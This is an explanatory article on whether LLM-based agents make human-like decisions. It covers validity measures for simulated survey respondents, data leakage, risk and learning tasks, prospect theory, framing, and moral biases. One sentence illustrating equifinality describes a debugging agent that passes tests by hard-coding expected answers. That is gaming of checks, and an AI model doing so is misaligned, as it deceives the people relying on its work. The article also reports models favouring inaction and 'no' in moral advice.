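# Do AI agents built on language models decide as people do? The evidence, its limits and the rules proposed for deployment

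## What the claim says and how it can be tested

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, without a person directing each step. Most recent agents choose their actions with a large language model (LLM), a neural network that predicts text. Social scientists use these agents in place of human subjects in surveys, experiments and simulated towns. Companies and individuals use them to shop, negotiate, answer customers and write software. Both groups often call the agents' decisions human-like.

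The claim that AI agents decide as people do is too broad to test until someone specifies whose decisions the agent is supposed to match, and how closely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, remarks that LLM agents are less predictable than ordinary software and change their behaviour from time to time, and that in this respect they resemble humans more than computers. But a program that chooses at random is unpredictable too, so unpredictability alone doesn't show that an agent decides as people do.

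### How an LLM becomes an agent

Developers first train a network on enormous quantities of text, from web pages and encyclopaedias to program code. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that the actual next word would have received a slightly higher probability. After a very large number of these adjustments, the developers have a base model. They have not taught it to make decisions, but people write down many of their decisions, along with their doubts and regrets. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, point out that LLMs pick up traces of how people reason, hesitate and choose. These traces are the main reason to expect human-like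 decisions at all, though they are skewed because Western and English-language text dominates the training data.

Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions. Developers train it on requests paired with good responses, and adjust it further using human ratings or, for models that reason at length, automatic checks of whether the answer was right. Because the aim is to make the model useful rather than typical of people, post-training can make it less human-like while improving it as a product. For example, a model that has learned to solve probability puzzles is a worse stand-in for the many people who get them wrong.

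An LLM on its own only produces text. An ordinary program wrapped around it turns the text into actions. Suppose a user asks for a broken kettle to be replaced by Friday for at most £40. The program observes by copying the text of a shop's web page into a prompt, together with the request and a list of permitted actions (search, open a link, add to basket, pay, ask the user). It recalls by adding stored notes that look relevant, such as a note that this user once returned an appliance for being too loud. The LLM chooses by writing out one of the permitted actions, perhaps opening the third search result. The program acts by following the link, and the new page becomes the next observation. This repeats until the LLM writes that the job is done or the program reaches its step limit. *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?*, a post from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, reduces the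 multi-step agent to a loop that executes the next step as long as the LLM's output is to continue.

The memory in this loop is usually stored text. The LLM's weights do not change between rounds, so a note affects the choice only if the program puts it back into the prompt. The LLM returns probabilities, and the program usually draws from them at random, so the same agent may pick a different kettle when shown the same page again. A finding about "LLM agents" is therefore about one model with one prompt and one program, and it may not hold if any of them changes.

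### Standing in for people, and acting for them

In simulation use, a researcher who wants to know what people would do asks an agent instead. The usual tool is a persona prompt, which describes a person (say, a 62-year-old retired nurse from Ohio who votes Republican) and tells the agent to answer as that person would. A digital twin is more ambitious and imitates a real individual, based on their own survey answers or interview. In delegated use, the agent decides or acts on behalf of a person or organisation, as the kettle buyer does. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, observe that delegation is close to the original sense of "agent". In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts for another, the principal.

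Their own experiment shows how the same behaviour can be a fault in simulation and a merit in delegation. They had LLM agents take part in matching markets, such as the allocation of school places, where applicants rank their choices and a fixed procedure determines who gets what. Under deferred acceptance, a standard procedure, an applicant cannot gain by misreporting. Human subjects in laboratories misreport anyway, perhaps because they fail to see this or distrust the procedure. The LLM agents told the truth at substantially higher rates than people in comparable experiments. An education authority that used these agents to forecast how parents will fill in the forms would therefore get it wrong, though a parent who let one of them fill in the form would probably be better off.

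Computer science has mostly built agents to achieve goals rather than to imitate people. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) recounts the view of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's best-known textbook, that AI concerns agents that "do the right thing". Engineers can often work back from a specified goal to a design that provably achieves it, which they can't do when the aim is to imitate human behaviour or thought. But somebody has to specify the goal. A self-driving car would be perfectly safe if it never left the garage, so safety can't be its only goal, and somebody also has to decide how smooth the ride should be.

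So a delegate does need to resemble its principal in one way, because it has to pursue what the principal wants. Hoshino and colleagues stress that an agent substituting for an individual must reflect that individual's preferences and beliefs, and that average human-likeness is not enough. The agent does not need to share the principal's mistakes, but these can be hard to tell apart from preferences. A saver who turns down a gamble with good odds may have a taste for safety, which the agent should respect, or a bias, which it should correct. Economists and psychologists have argued over such cases for decades, and a score for human-likeness does not settle them.

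### Four claims of rising strength

The claim that agents decide like people may mean that their behaviour looks believable, that their group averages match those of people, that their individual choices match, or that the process behind the choices matches.

Testing believability requires only judges. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Taillandier and colleagues cite a recent version in which judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of early 2025, for the human 73% of the time, and Meta's older Llama-3.1 56% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both. Researchers who simulate societies rely heavily on this sort of evidence. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations with interacting LLM agents, including the simulated town of Smallville, and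 found that many relied on subjective judgements alone. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, counted 22 of the 35 that used believability as their main criterion.

Believability is little guide to averages because a judge reads one conversation at a time. Each of a hundred simulated voters can give a plausible account of voting for the incumbent. If all hundred vote that way, the simulated election is wrong, but a judge can't detect the error from any single transcript.

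To test group averages, a researcher runs the same study on people and on agents and compares the mean answers, the whole distribution of answers or, in an experiment, the direction and size of the effect. The comparison should also include effects that people do not show, because a tool that finds an effect nearly everywhere will agree with most positive findings but give little help in predicting which new ideas will fail. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the evidence offered for using LLMs as stand-ins for people. In its largest example, a set of 156 earlier studies, LLMs reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects that those studies had reported. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

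Simulated people can match real people on average without matching them individually. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, a 2025 study of simulated shoppers, reports that role-playing agents and real customers took similar numbers of conversational turns and finished the task at comparable rates, but the overlap in the exact products they chose was 2%. Testing a claim about individuals requires paired data, meaning answers to the same questions from a real person and from that person's simulation, with the real answers kept out of the prompt.

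The ladder is not perfectly regular, because a simulation can predict each person's answers well and still understate how much answers vary across the sample or exaggerate how strongly attitudes are correlated, as Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Hullman and colleagues explain that small errors can cause such distortions when they are correlated with what is being studied. Suppose that Democrats and Republicans both donate $20 on average, and that a simulation is $1 too high for every Democrat and $1 too low for every Republican. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, yet the simulation shows a false $2 gap between the parties. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which using LLM labels with 90% accuracy in a regression biased the estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence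 intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Different processes can also produce the same result. Zhao and colleagues quote an illustration from the philosopher Carl Craver: two sticks marked with logarithmic scales (a slide rule) will reproduce a person's multiplication, though most people do not multiply that way. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, borrow the term equifinality for this. For example, two negotiators may win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Two debugging agents may pass the same tests, though one has repaired the fault and the other has hard-coded the expected answers.

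Let π_A and π_B be two agents' decision rules, M the score and φ the property of interest, such as the strategy. If M(π_A) = M(π_B) while φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), the score does not identify the property, and collecting more scores of the same kind will not help. The evaluator has to look at the sequence of actions, or change the situation and see whether the choices change as they should. For example, the evaluator could alter the star ratings shown to a shopping agent while keeping the customer's wishes fixed. An agent that goes by ratings alone will switch products, while one that goes by the customer's wishes mostly will not. Asking the LLM for its reasons is a poor substitute. Hullman and colleagues collect studies in which the stated reasoning left out features of the prompt that had systematically affected the answer.

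Zhao and colleagues turn the demand for process into a scale for simulations, from 0 to 3. A sandbox with no defined target is at level 0. At level 1, the simulation reproduces a defined pattern, such as users of a simulated social network splitting into opposed camps. At level 2, its makers state which of its parts correspond to which real causes, for example that a feed favouring popular posts drives the camps apart. At level 3, they add evidence that could have contradicted this explanation, such as a run in which the feed favours popular posts less. The higher levels matter for predicting what would happen under conditions that nobody has observed, because a simulation can reproduce a pattern without capturing its causes.

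Many uses don't require this. Taillandier and colleagues think believable agents are good enough for training games and role-play. For exploratory modelling, they want results that hold up when someone rewords the prompt or swaps the LLM. For causal explanation, they want the LLM confined to a small part of an explicit model that others can inspect. They regard precise forecasts, such as those of election results, as unsupported for off-the-shelf LLMs. This judgment may be too sweeping because, as Zhao and colleagues note, checking predictions against observed outcomes may be enough where such checks are possible, however the predictions are made.

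### The measures

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, define the accuracy of a simulation of individuals as

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range of the scale)

where the mean absolute deviation is the average distance between a person's answer and the simulation's. A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of 6, so a simulation that answers 6 where the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Where the answers are categories with no distance between them (married, widowed, divorced), researchers count exact matches and call that accuracy too. The two kinds are not comparable.

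Correlation across people shows whether the people who gave higher answers than others have simulations that did the same. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Some studies instead correlate across questions within each person, and Peng and colleagues note that one such study reported much higher figures. A simulation can score well on that measure just by reflecting that nearly everyone agrees with some statements more than with others.

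The ratio of standard deviations is the spread of the simulated answers divided by the spread of the real ones. A ratio below 1 means the simulated people are more alike than the real people, a distortion called variance compression. When the best choice can be calculated, researchers also check for hyper-rationality, which means the simulated choices are closer to the best one than people's choices are.

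Negative log-likelihood applies when the model gives a probability for each possible choice. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person actually did, averaged over all the real choices. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.30, so lower is better and confident errors raise the average sharply. Pure guessing scores 0.69 per choice with two options and 1.95 with seven, so a model's score can be interpreted only alongside the guessing score.

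### Five people and one question

In this invented example, five people rate how willing they would be to let an app manage their savings, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). One simulation gives everyone the same middling answer, and another is always one point too high. The last row shows the people's own answers to the same question two weeks later.

| | Asha | Ben | Carla | Dan | Ewa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
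| Real answer | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Flat simulation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shifted simulation | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Own answer, two weeks later | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The flat simulation is off by 2 for Asha, by 2 for Ewa and by 0 for the rest. Its mean absolute deviation is 4/5 = 0.8, and its accuracy is 1 − 0.8/6 = 0.87. The same arithmetic gives the other scores.

| | Accuracy | Exact matches | Correlation | Ratio of standard deviations |
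|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat simulation | 0.87 | 60% | undefined | 0 |
| Shifted simulation | 0.83 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random answers, in the long run | 0.68 | 14% | 0 | about 1.6 |
| Own answers, two weeks later | 0.97 | 80% | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The flat simulation scores higher on accuracy than the shifted one, and it matches the group average of 4 exactly. But it gives the same answer for everyone, so it contains no information about how people differ, and its correlation cannot be calculated (Peng and colleagues enter a 0 in such cases). A bank that wants to find customers like Ewa cannot use it, but could find her with the shifted simulation, even though that simulation is wrong about every person.

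Under negative log-likelihood, the flat simulation's penalty is infinite if it puts all its probability on 4, because it gave Asha's and Ewa's answers no chance. A model that gives every person a 60% chance of answering 4 and a 20% chance each of answering 2 or 6 scores 0.95, far better than the 1.95 for guessing. That model matches the group's distribution but still does not distinguish Asha from Ewa.

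Real data show the same difference between accuracy and correlation. For one outcome, a question about feeling a lack of control, Peng and colleagues compared simulations given only demographic facts with simulations given each person's full set of earlier answers. With the full answers, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

### What a score should be compared with

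An accuracy of 0.7 on this formula is little better than answering at random, since the random answers in the table score 0.68. Across Peng and colleagues' studies, random answers scored 0.629, and an LLM that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, only 0.014 less than the full digital twins.

A tougher baseline predicts the most common answer for everyone, as the flat simulation does. On the questions that Park and colleagues took from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, random guessing matched people's answers 35% of the time and the most common answer matched 59.3%. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 79.5% of the time, which is the test-retest agreement. That leaves about 20 percentage points, between 59.3% and 79.5%, in which a simulation can show some knowledge of individuals.

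Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by the test-retest figure and report the result as a percentage of what people themselves achieve. This is reasonable, because nobody should expect a simulation to reproduce answers that people do not reproduce, but it makes weak simulations look better than they are. In the invented case, the flat simulation scores 90% (0.87 divided by 0.97), and on the survey questions, always guessing the most common answer would score 75%. A fairer calculation subtracts the baseline from both figures before dividing, so that such guessing scores zero.

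Test-retest agreement is a practical ceiling on a simulation's accuracy, but a simulation can exceed it. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time, more or less at random. Two of that person's answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a simulation that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time.

### Data leakage

These comparisons mean little if the test was in the model's training data. LLMs are trained on text that includes published psychology and economics, so a model may reproduce a famous result from that text without any tendency to behave that way in a new situation, a problem called data leakage. Peng and colleagues found an apparent case involving the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is preselected. Their digital twins showed a strong default effect in a classic, widely published version of the experiment and none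 in a newly designed one. Differences between the two designs might explain some of that, but leakage is the likelier explanation, and Peng and colleagues favour it.

Answers can also leak through the prompt. If an interview transcript contains the answer to a survey question, the model can copy it. Park and colleagues removed the questions that overlapped substantively with their interviews, but the answers to about one in ten scored questions still appeared in the transcripts. Using those answers is legitimate when the goal is to predict a particular person's responses, but predictions that rely on them are not evidence that the model can infer unstated attitudes.

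Hullman and colleagues explain why leakage makes generalisation unreliable. A researcher who tests a model on some scenarios and then relies on it for others assumes that its error on the tested scenarios is a fair estimate of its error on the rest. If the tested scenarios were in the training text, that estimate is too low. Few researchers check for this. A review cited by Hullman and colleagues found that only one of 53 studies had compared LLMs with people on new scenarios. Researchers can address the problem by using a model whose developers have published its training data, or a study that postdates the training. The developers of the largest commercial models, which have tended to imitate people best, typically publish only a cut-off date for the training data.

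Researchers who accept a narrower claim can still estimate the error reliably when the model has memorised some of the scenarios. They define a finite family of scenarios in advance, for example every version of a bargaining game with two to six players and a given set of stakes, and have people play a random sample of them. They use one part of the sample to choose the prompt and the other to measure the error. The estimate then applies to the whole family, but not to scenarios outside it.

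## Laboratory tests of risk, learning and bias

Psychologists have many tasks that show how people handle risk, learn from rewards and make mistakes. These tasks fit easily into a prompt, and the usual human results are well known. For many tasks, researchers can also calculate the best strategy and so check whether a model is hyper-rational. Some models' choices are far from both the best strategy and what people choose.

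### Decks, boxes and cards

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave three of these tasks to five models released in 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-R1. They also recruited 360 people, with an average age of 19, at two Chinese universities and assigned 120 to each task. They reworded the tasks and changed the payoffs to make it harder for the models to rely on memorised studies.

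The Iowa Gambling Task tests learning under uncertainty. The player draws 80 cards, one at a time, from four decks of unknown content. Decks A and B pay more per card than C and D, but their penalties are so large that they are the worse choice in the long run. In the standard version, as *BioLLMAgent* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, half the draws from A and C bring a penalty, compared with a tenth of those from B and D. A player's score is the share of draws from the good decks (C and D) minus the share from the bad ones (A and B).

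All five models scored significantly higher than people. By the last ten rounds, both people and models were drawing mostly from the good decks. People split their draws about evenly between C and D, which are equally profitable. But GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini drew more from D, where penalties are rare, and o4-mini and DeepSeek drew more from C, where penalties are smaller but more frequent.

The Cambridge Gambling Task requires no learning. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, guesses the colour of the one that hides a coin, and bets 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95% of the current score. The models picked the more common colour nearly every time, while people often didn't, especially when the split was only six to four. People bet around a quarter of their score at six to four and far more at nine to one. The models adjusted their bets to the odds much less, and DeepSeek and o4-mini bet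 around 90% whatever the odds.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each match was correct. After eight correct matches in a row, the matching rule changes without notice.

| Compared with people | Iowa score | Cambridge score | Wisconsin score | Usual Cambridge bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | higher | same | higher | under 50% |
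| o4-mini | higher | higher | higher | about 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | higher | higher | higher | over 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | higher | lower | higher | under 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | higher | higher | same | about 90% |

Most of the models did better than people on most of the tasks, but they didn't adjust their bets to the odds as people do. Whether flat betting is a fault depends on the aim. If p is the chance that the more common colour is right and b is the share of the score at stake, the expected change in the score is b(2p − 1). This is positive whenever p is above one half, so a player who cares only about the expected score should bet the maximum even at six to four. Li and colleagues use that strategy as their benchmark, and o4-mini and DeepSeek came closest to it. However, the strategy can quickly lose almost the whole score. One win and one loss at 95% turn 100 points into 9.75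 (100 × 1.95 × 0.05), while the same two results at 25% leave 93.75. People's caution at weak odds looks reasonable if the aim is to avoid such losses. GPT-4o's steady bets of less than half its score don't suit either aim very well.

The models' failure to adjust their bets matters most for simulating human participants. Li and colleagues point out that in people this failure is a marker of psychiatric conditions, including addiction and depression. A psychiatrist who used these models in place of healthy volunteers would have a comparison group that resembled patients in the behavior being studied.

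People and models also made different kinds of errors on the card-sorting task, though this difference is easier to explain away. People made more random errors than perseverative ones, which come from keeping to an old rule after it has changed. Every model except DeepSeek did the reverse. Even a perfect player makes one perseverative error each time the rule changes, because that error is the first sign of the change. These unavoidable errors will outnumber random ones in a player who makes few random errors, so the models' pattern may not be a sign of rigidity.

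### What the fitted parameters add

Li and colleagues wanted to compare how the players learned as well as how they scored, so they fitted a mathematical model of choice to the records from each task. In the one for the Iowa task, each deck j has a stored value E_j, which changes after every draw:

E_j(new) = A × E_j(old) + u

where u is the felt value of the card and enters only for the deck just drawn. A, which Li and colleagues call the learning rate, is the fraction of the old value that survives each round. A gain of x has a felt value of x^α, and a loss of the same size has −λx^α, so α measures sensitivity to the size of outcomes and λ measures loss aversion. A fourth parameter, c, is choice consistency, or how reliably the player takes the deck with the highest stored value.

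All five models had a higher A, α and c than people, which suggests that they retained more of their history, reacted more strongly to outcomes and chose less randomly. All but GPT-4o also had a higher λ, which suggests that they reacted especially strongly to penalties. With some exceptions, the other two tasks gave similar results. For instance, most models reacted more strongly than people to being told that a match was right or wrong.

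The set-up may explain part of this. In every round, the prompt gave the model its previous choices and their outcomes. People saw each result on one page and made their next choice on another, so they probably relied more on memory. People who could write down their choices and results might also have a higher A.

Researchers can build human-like learning into an agent. Zuo and colleagues combine an LLM, which supplies preferences based on a persona prompt, with a learning model that they fit to data from human players of the Iowa task. The combination reproduces human patterns of play, but much of the resemblance comes from the human data used to fit the learning model, so it is weak evidence about the LLM.

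### Prospect theory and one gamble

Loss aversion comes from prospect theory, an account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have or expect. The value of an outcome x is

v(x) = x^α, if x is zero or more

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β, if x is below zero

With exponents below 1, the curve flattens as amounts grow, so a second $100 matters less than the first. A λ above 1 makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain. The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, because people tend to give too much weight to rare events and too little to likely ones.

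Take an even chance to win $110 or lose $100. The expected value is 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100 = +5, so someone who goes by expected value accepts. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated both exponents at 0.88 and λ at 2.25. With these figures, and leaving out the decision weights, the gamble is worth

0.5 × 110^0.88 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100^0.88 = 31.3 − 64.7 ≈ −33

Declining is worth 0, so this person declines. With the same exponents, the answer switches to acceptance once λ falls below about 1.09.

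Several current models are close to that point. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports estimates of λ between 0.88 and 1.59 for nine models, compared with 2.25 in the classic human estimate and about 1.96 in a recent pooling of many studies. Prospect theory still described the choices of eight of the nine better than rival theories, partly because these models preferred a sure option when expected values were equal. So a good fit to prospect theory doesn't imply human-level loss aversion. A high λ in the Iowa task also doesn't contradict a λ near 1 here, because drawing from unknown decks and choosing between described gambles are different problems.

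The reference point produces a second effect, framing. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard demonstration. Kahneman and Tversky told people that they had been given 1,000, and offered them either 500 more for certain or an even chance of 1,000 more. Most took the sure 500. In a separate question, they told the same people that they had been given 2,000, and offered them either a certain loss of 500 or an even chance of losing 1,000. Most gambled, even though both questions offer the same choice between ending with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000.

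### Reasoning and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports a test of 20 LLMs and 360 Americans on choices of this kind. The researchers used three pairs of gambles that were similar to the classic ones but not identical. They varied the order, whether the gambles involved gains or losses, whether they were described by stated probabilities or by a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, and whether reasons were requested. Across all these versions, they correlated how often a model picked an option with how often people did, and with the choices of a hypothetical player who always takes the higher expected payoff.

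The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, chose much as the imaginary player did. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations with that player of 0.86 to 1, and order and framing had little effect on their choices. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations below 0.5, and their choices changed with order and framing.

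The conversational models were slightly closer to people than the other models were, but the highest correlation between any leading model and the human answers was only 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Framing also affected the conversational models more than it affected people. A test that only checked whether a framing effect exists would have counted these models as matching people.

Models' choices also depend on how a risk is presented. When Ge and colleagues replaced stated probabilities with lists of past payoffs, the leading conversational models became much less rational and somewhat more like people, while the leading reasoning models changed only moderately. People, by contrast, chose the option with the higher expected payoff more often when given the lists. An agent that reads a supplier's delivery record may therefore treat the same risk differently from one that reads "late 10%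 of the time".

The split most likely comes from post-training. Two versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, share a base model, but the version later trained to reason fell in the first group and the version trained to follow instructions fell in the second. Two sizes of Qwen, another open model, showed the same contrast. But training a model to reason does not remove every bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes an earlier test of eight biases in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models but did not show a comparable advantage on the other biases. Framing may also still affect advice. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of seven models that answered high-stakes questions. Stating the same probability as a gain or as a loss changed the type of recommendation in about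 a third of the matched sets, mostly to or from an uncertain answer.

Ge and colleagues also show how much fitted parameters can mislead. Under one version of prospect theory, the human exponent was 0.04, which implies extreme risk aversion and sets people sharply apart from the models. Under another version it was 0.87, the same as GPT-5.1's, and the difference lay instead in how consistently they chose, especially among losses. The two versions fitted the data about equally well. These figures come from only three pairs of gambles, so the grouping of the models is more reliable than any single parameter. The same caution applies to the learning rates and loss aversion estimated in the Iowa task, where a different formula might attribute the differences to other parameters.

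### Human biases on the road

*Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. GPT-5 played 3,000 commuters choosing between two routes with the same average travel time, one steady and one more variable. In five cases every commuter would arrive within the limit, so an early arrival counted as a gain. In five others nobody could be early, so any delay counted as a loss. The share choosing the steady route fell from 66% in the gain cases to 41% in the loss cases, the shift that prospect theory predicts.

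The fitted parameters were also close to human ones. The agents had exponents of 0.40 for gains and 0.64 for losses and a λ of 1.43, compared with 0.37, 0.59 and 1.51 for human travellers in an earlier experiment. Because the exponent is higher for losses than for gains, λ alone understates the loss aversion. With either set of parameters, a ten-minute loss weighs about 2.5 times as much as a ten-minute gain. When Han and colleagues used the agents' parameters to predict the human travellers' choices, the total error was 0.068, lower than the 0.081 from the human parameters.

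However, the researchers had written much of the risk attitude into the prompts. They used ten profiles, five cautious, three neutral and two adventurous, and told the model how attitudes to risk should affect the choice. The retired worker, for example, was "averse to time variability". In the gain cases, the simulated retired workers, parents and business managers took the steady route every time, and the students and video bloggers never did. The group average thus depends heavily on how many cautious profiles the researchers included.

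The shift between gains and losses is better evidence, because the profiles don't explicitly describe it. But a simple preference for punctuality could explain at least some of it, since the variable route was 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to get the agent there on time in every loss case. The students and bloggers went against the theory, taking the steady route slightly more often when they faced losses.

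The effect of a persona prompt on a model's choices seems to vary by task. In Li and colleagues' tasks, giving GPT-4o an age, gender, ethnicity or taste for risk left its pattern of play much the same. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *XChoice* that demographic details can also push choices in the wrong direction. They asked five LLMs to divide up the day as each of 4,307 respondents to an American time-use survey would. Being Black was associated with more leisure relative to miscellaneous activities in the survey data, but with less in the answers of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3.

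### What models expect of people

To simulate people, a model must predict how they behave, and the models tested overestimated how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to predict people's choices in nearly 10,000 gambles, taken from a larger collection with known human answers. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, while people's real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that option. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's real choices was 0.61.

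Asking GPT-4o to make the choice itself, as a participant would, made little difference, and its choices still had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value. Researchers also report this hyper-rationality in digital twins. When GPT-4-Turbo answered without step-by-step reasoning, its answers in some cases seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. In a side test, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys. These predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

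Liu and colleagues suggest that editing is partly to blame, because people remove mistakes from books and articles before the text becomes training data. They also found that people, like the models, assume others are rational when they infer what someone wants from that person's choices. GPT-4o's inferences in such a task correlated with people's at 0.97. This shared assumption is another reason to distrust believability as a test, since a simulated customer who always picks the better deal will seem human to a judge who expects customers to do so.

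### Moral choices

The models' errors are different in moral questions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared LLMs with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than people in these. The other 13 set costs and benefits against moral rules, as in decisions about assisted suicide or whistle-blowing. In these, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, which is a preference for doing nothing even where action might help more people.

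A second study, with 474 people, confirmed this and found another bias: most of the models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no". Such a model may advise against reporting a colleague when asked "Should I report it?" and against keeping quiet when asked "Should I keep quiet?". A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday disputes adapted from Reddit. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer versions have since replaced.

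The omission bias in LLMs exaggerates a human tendency to prefer inaction, but their leaning towards "no" has no human counterpart in these data. Because of this second bias, a company whose agent screens complaints could get opposite decisions by rewording a form.

### Separating recall from wording and training

Data leakage is a particular risk with famous questions, such as those Bini and colleagues took from the original publications. They tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that more advanced models were more human-like on questions about preferences but more rational on questions about beliefs, which have correct answers. On the six preference questions, Claude 3 Opus gave the usual human answer to four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. On the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the older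 Gemini 1.0 Pro two.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings explains the first trend, and that more data and computing power explain the second. Both trends could also result from models recalling text about these experiments. Textbooks report what most people chose in the first kind of question and give the correct solution to the second, and larger models usually retain more text. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) cites evidence that models often solve well-known problems by matching familiar wording, without being able to apply the same logic to other problems.

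Testing models on new numbers helps to rule this out. In another of Bini and colleagues' tests, the model saw 40 values of a random series and forecast the next two. Each value followed the rule x_t = μ + ρx_(t−1) + ε_t, where ρ is the degree to which one value carries over to the next and ε_t is random noise. People overestimate ρ, and so did GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, while larger models in the same families came close to the true value. The answers to a random series are not in any textbook, so this result is better evidence of a general tendency, which was human-like in the smaller models and mostly absent from the larger ones.

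Changing the payoffs and wording, as Li and colleagues did, only partly prevents a model from answering from memory. The model can't repeat a published score for decks with new payoffs, but it may still recognise four decks with hidden penalties and recall which kind to avoid. A better method is to generate many different situations for each bias. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, building 30,000 tests for 30 biases and running them on 20 models.

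A mismatch with people is just as ambiguous, because it may come from the prompt. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter the models' moral judgements, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgements do not hold. The remedy is to swap the labels, the order of the options and the direction of the question, and to count a choice as a preference only if it stays the same. Li and colleagues rotated the order of the options for this reason. They also tested GPT-4o, but no other model, on up to 19 variants of each task, with different scores and with economic or medical settings, and the pattern held. Repeating the same prompt matters too. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) tested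 seven early models on classic reasoning problems and found that their wrong answers often differed from those people give and changed from one run to the next.

Testing the influence of post-training requires comparing models that share a base, as Cheung and colleagues did with Llama 3.1. By Dolan's account, the version tuned as a chatbot showed both moral biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. This suggests that chatbot training caused the biases, at least in that family of models. But post-training may not always make models less human-like, since *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites one study in which intuitive errors faded in ChatGPT and another in which instruction training added biases that the base model had lacked.

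Whatever their design, studies should also test people on the new version. Ge and colleagues compared their models with 360 new participants. If they had used the textbook account of framing instead, they might have mistaken the conversational models' exaggerated effect for a human one. The strongest evidence of a human-like tendency would be a bias that appears in both people and the model on new problems, and remains when the labels and the order change. If the base model also shows the bias, chatbot training can't be its source. None of these studies combines all these checks.

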